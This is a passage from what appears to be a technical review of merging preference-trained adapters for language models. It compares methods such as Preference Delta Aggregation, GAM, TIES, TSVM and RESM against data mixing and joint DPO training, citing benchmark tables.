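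The gain appeared only after the final training stage. On Qwen2.5-7B, the merged model averaged 35.7 before that stage, below the untrained model's 41.2, and its win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Continuing with plain DPO raised the average score to 46.4, and adding the KL penalty raised it to 49.0. Simply averaging the adapters had already reached 46.4 without the final stage.

The length of the combined weight change may explain the collapse. When only one adapter changes a weight, Kim and Lee's rule keeps that change at full size, whereas a plain average of four adapters divides it by four. If the four adapters' changes were equally long and at right angles to each other, the plain average would be half as long as one of them, while the rule could produce a change up to twice as long as one of them, or four times as long as the plain average.

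The most useful result for weight editing is that the plain average beat DPO on all four models with three quarters of the training steps. However, the adapters also had sorted data, weighted pairs and prompts that named the target value, so separate training may not account for the whole gain. When Kim and Lee trained a single adapter on the same sorted data and kept the rest of the pipeline, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0 instead of 49.0, so using separate adapters did help.

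### Preference Delta Aggregation

MAPES divides one dataset by value. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead merges adapters trained on responses from different pairs of weak models. Its method, Preference Delta Aggregation, builds on Geng's finding that a strong model can learn from the difference between two weaker ones. In each model family, the larger model supplies the preferred responses and the smaller model supplies the dispreferred ones.

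They tested it on reasoning, using DPO with three families, and on answering questions with a search tool, using ORPO with four families. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one loss. They switched to it for search because DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%.

Geometric Alignment Merging (GAM) splits each adapter into a set of input directions, a set of output directions and a small matrix connecting them. It rotates both sets of directions to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible, and adjusts the small matrix so that the adapter's effect stays the same. Then it averages each of the three parts across adapters and multiplies the averages together. TIES, an older merging rule, drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B.

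| Method | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Best single adapter | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| Training on two datasets in turn | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| Joint training on all datasets | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Plain average of adapters | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| TIES | 77.7 | 57.4 |
| GAM | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Every merge beat joint training on the same data. For search, joint training and merging used the same 30,608 pairs and almost the same number of steps (227 and 225), so extra training does not explain the gap. Extending the best single adapter's training to 236 steps raised its score only to 54.1. But on reasoning, plainly averaging the adapters scored lower than the best single adapter, so adding weaker adapters helped there only with a more careful merging rule.

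Sun and colleagues checked the effect of step length, which the other merging studies mostly leave out. On one search benchmark, averaging the parts without rotating them scored 36.9. Lengthening that merged change to match GAM's raised the score to 37.2, and GAM itself scored 38.2, so most of GAM's advantage there came from the rotation rather than a longer step. They did not compare GAM with a longer step from the best single adapter, as in ExPO.

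The method also depends on choosing good sources. Responses from one family of search models lowered the trained model's score by 1.3 points on the same benchmark. The labels were noisy too. When exactly one answer in a reasoning pair was correct, the larger model had written it only about two thirds of the time.

### Mixing data or merging models

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared the two approaches more broadly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on preference data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Some runs used a mixture of all the data, adjusted in three ways. For the merges, they trained five models on different parts of the data and tested 13 methods of combining their weights. The table shows selected results, measured as the average percentage gain over the starting model on the three goals.

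| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture set by rules of thumb | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Mixture selected by a reward model | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| Mixture selected to reduce conflicts | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Sum of task vectors | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Rewarded soup | 9.6% | −0.2% |
| TIES | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| TSVM | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 15.0% | 3.4% |

TSVM splits each weight change into its main directions and makes the directions from different models orthogonal before adding them. RESM, the researchers' method, also filters out changes it treats as noise and keeps a different number of directions in each layer.

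Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing data, but their results support this for only some merging methods. On each model, only four of the 13 methods beat the best data mixture, and only TSVM and RESM did so on both. Sasaki and Sato cite these results in support of adding DPO changes, but the plain sum of task vectors, the method closest to their theory, did worse than the best mixture on both models and worse than all three mixtures on Llama.

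Most of RESM's lead on Llama comes from a single test of refusals, OR-Bench, where the score rose from 27.0 to 69.3. The best mixture reached 50.1 there but had a slightly higher helpfulness average than RESM, 60.4 against 59.6. Merging also had more chances to produce the highest score by luck, because 13 merging methods were compared with three mixtures.
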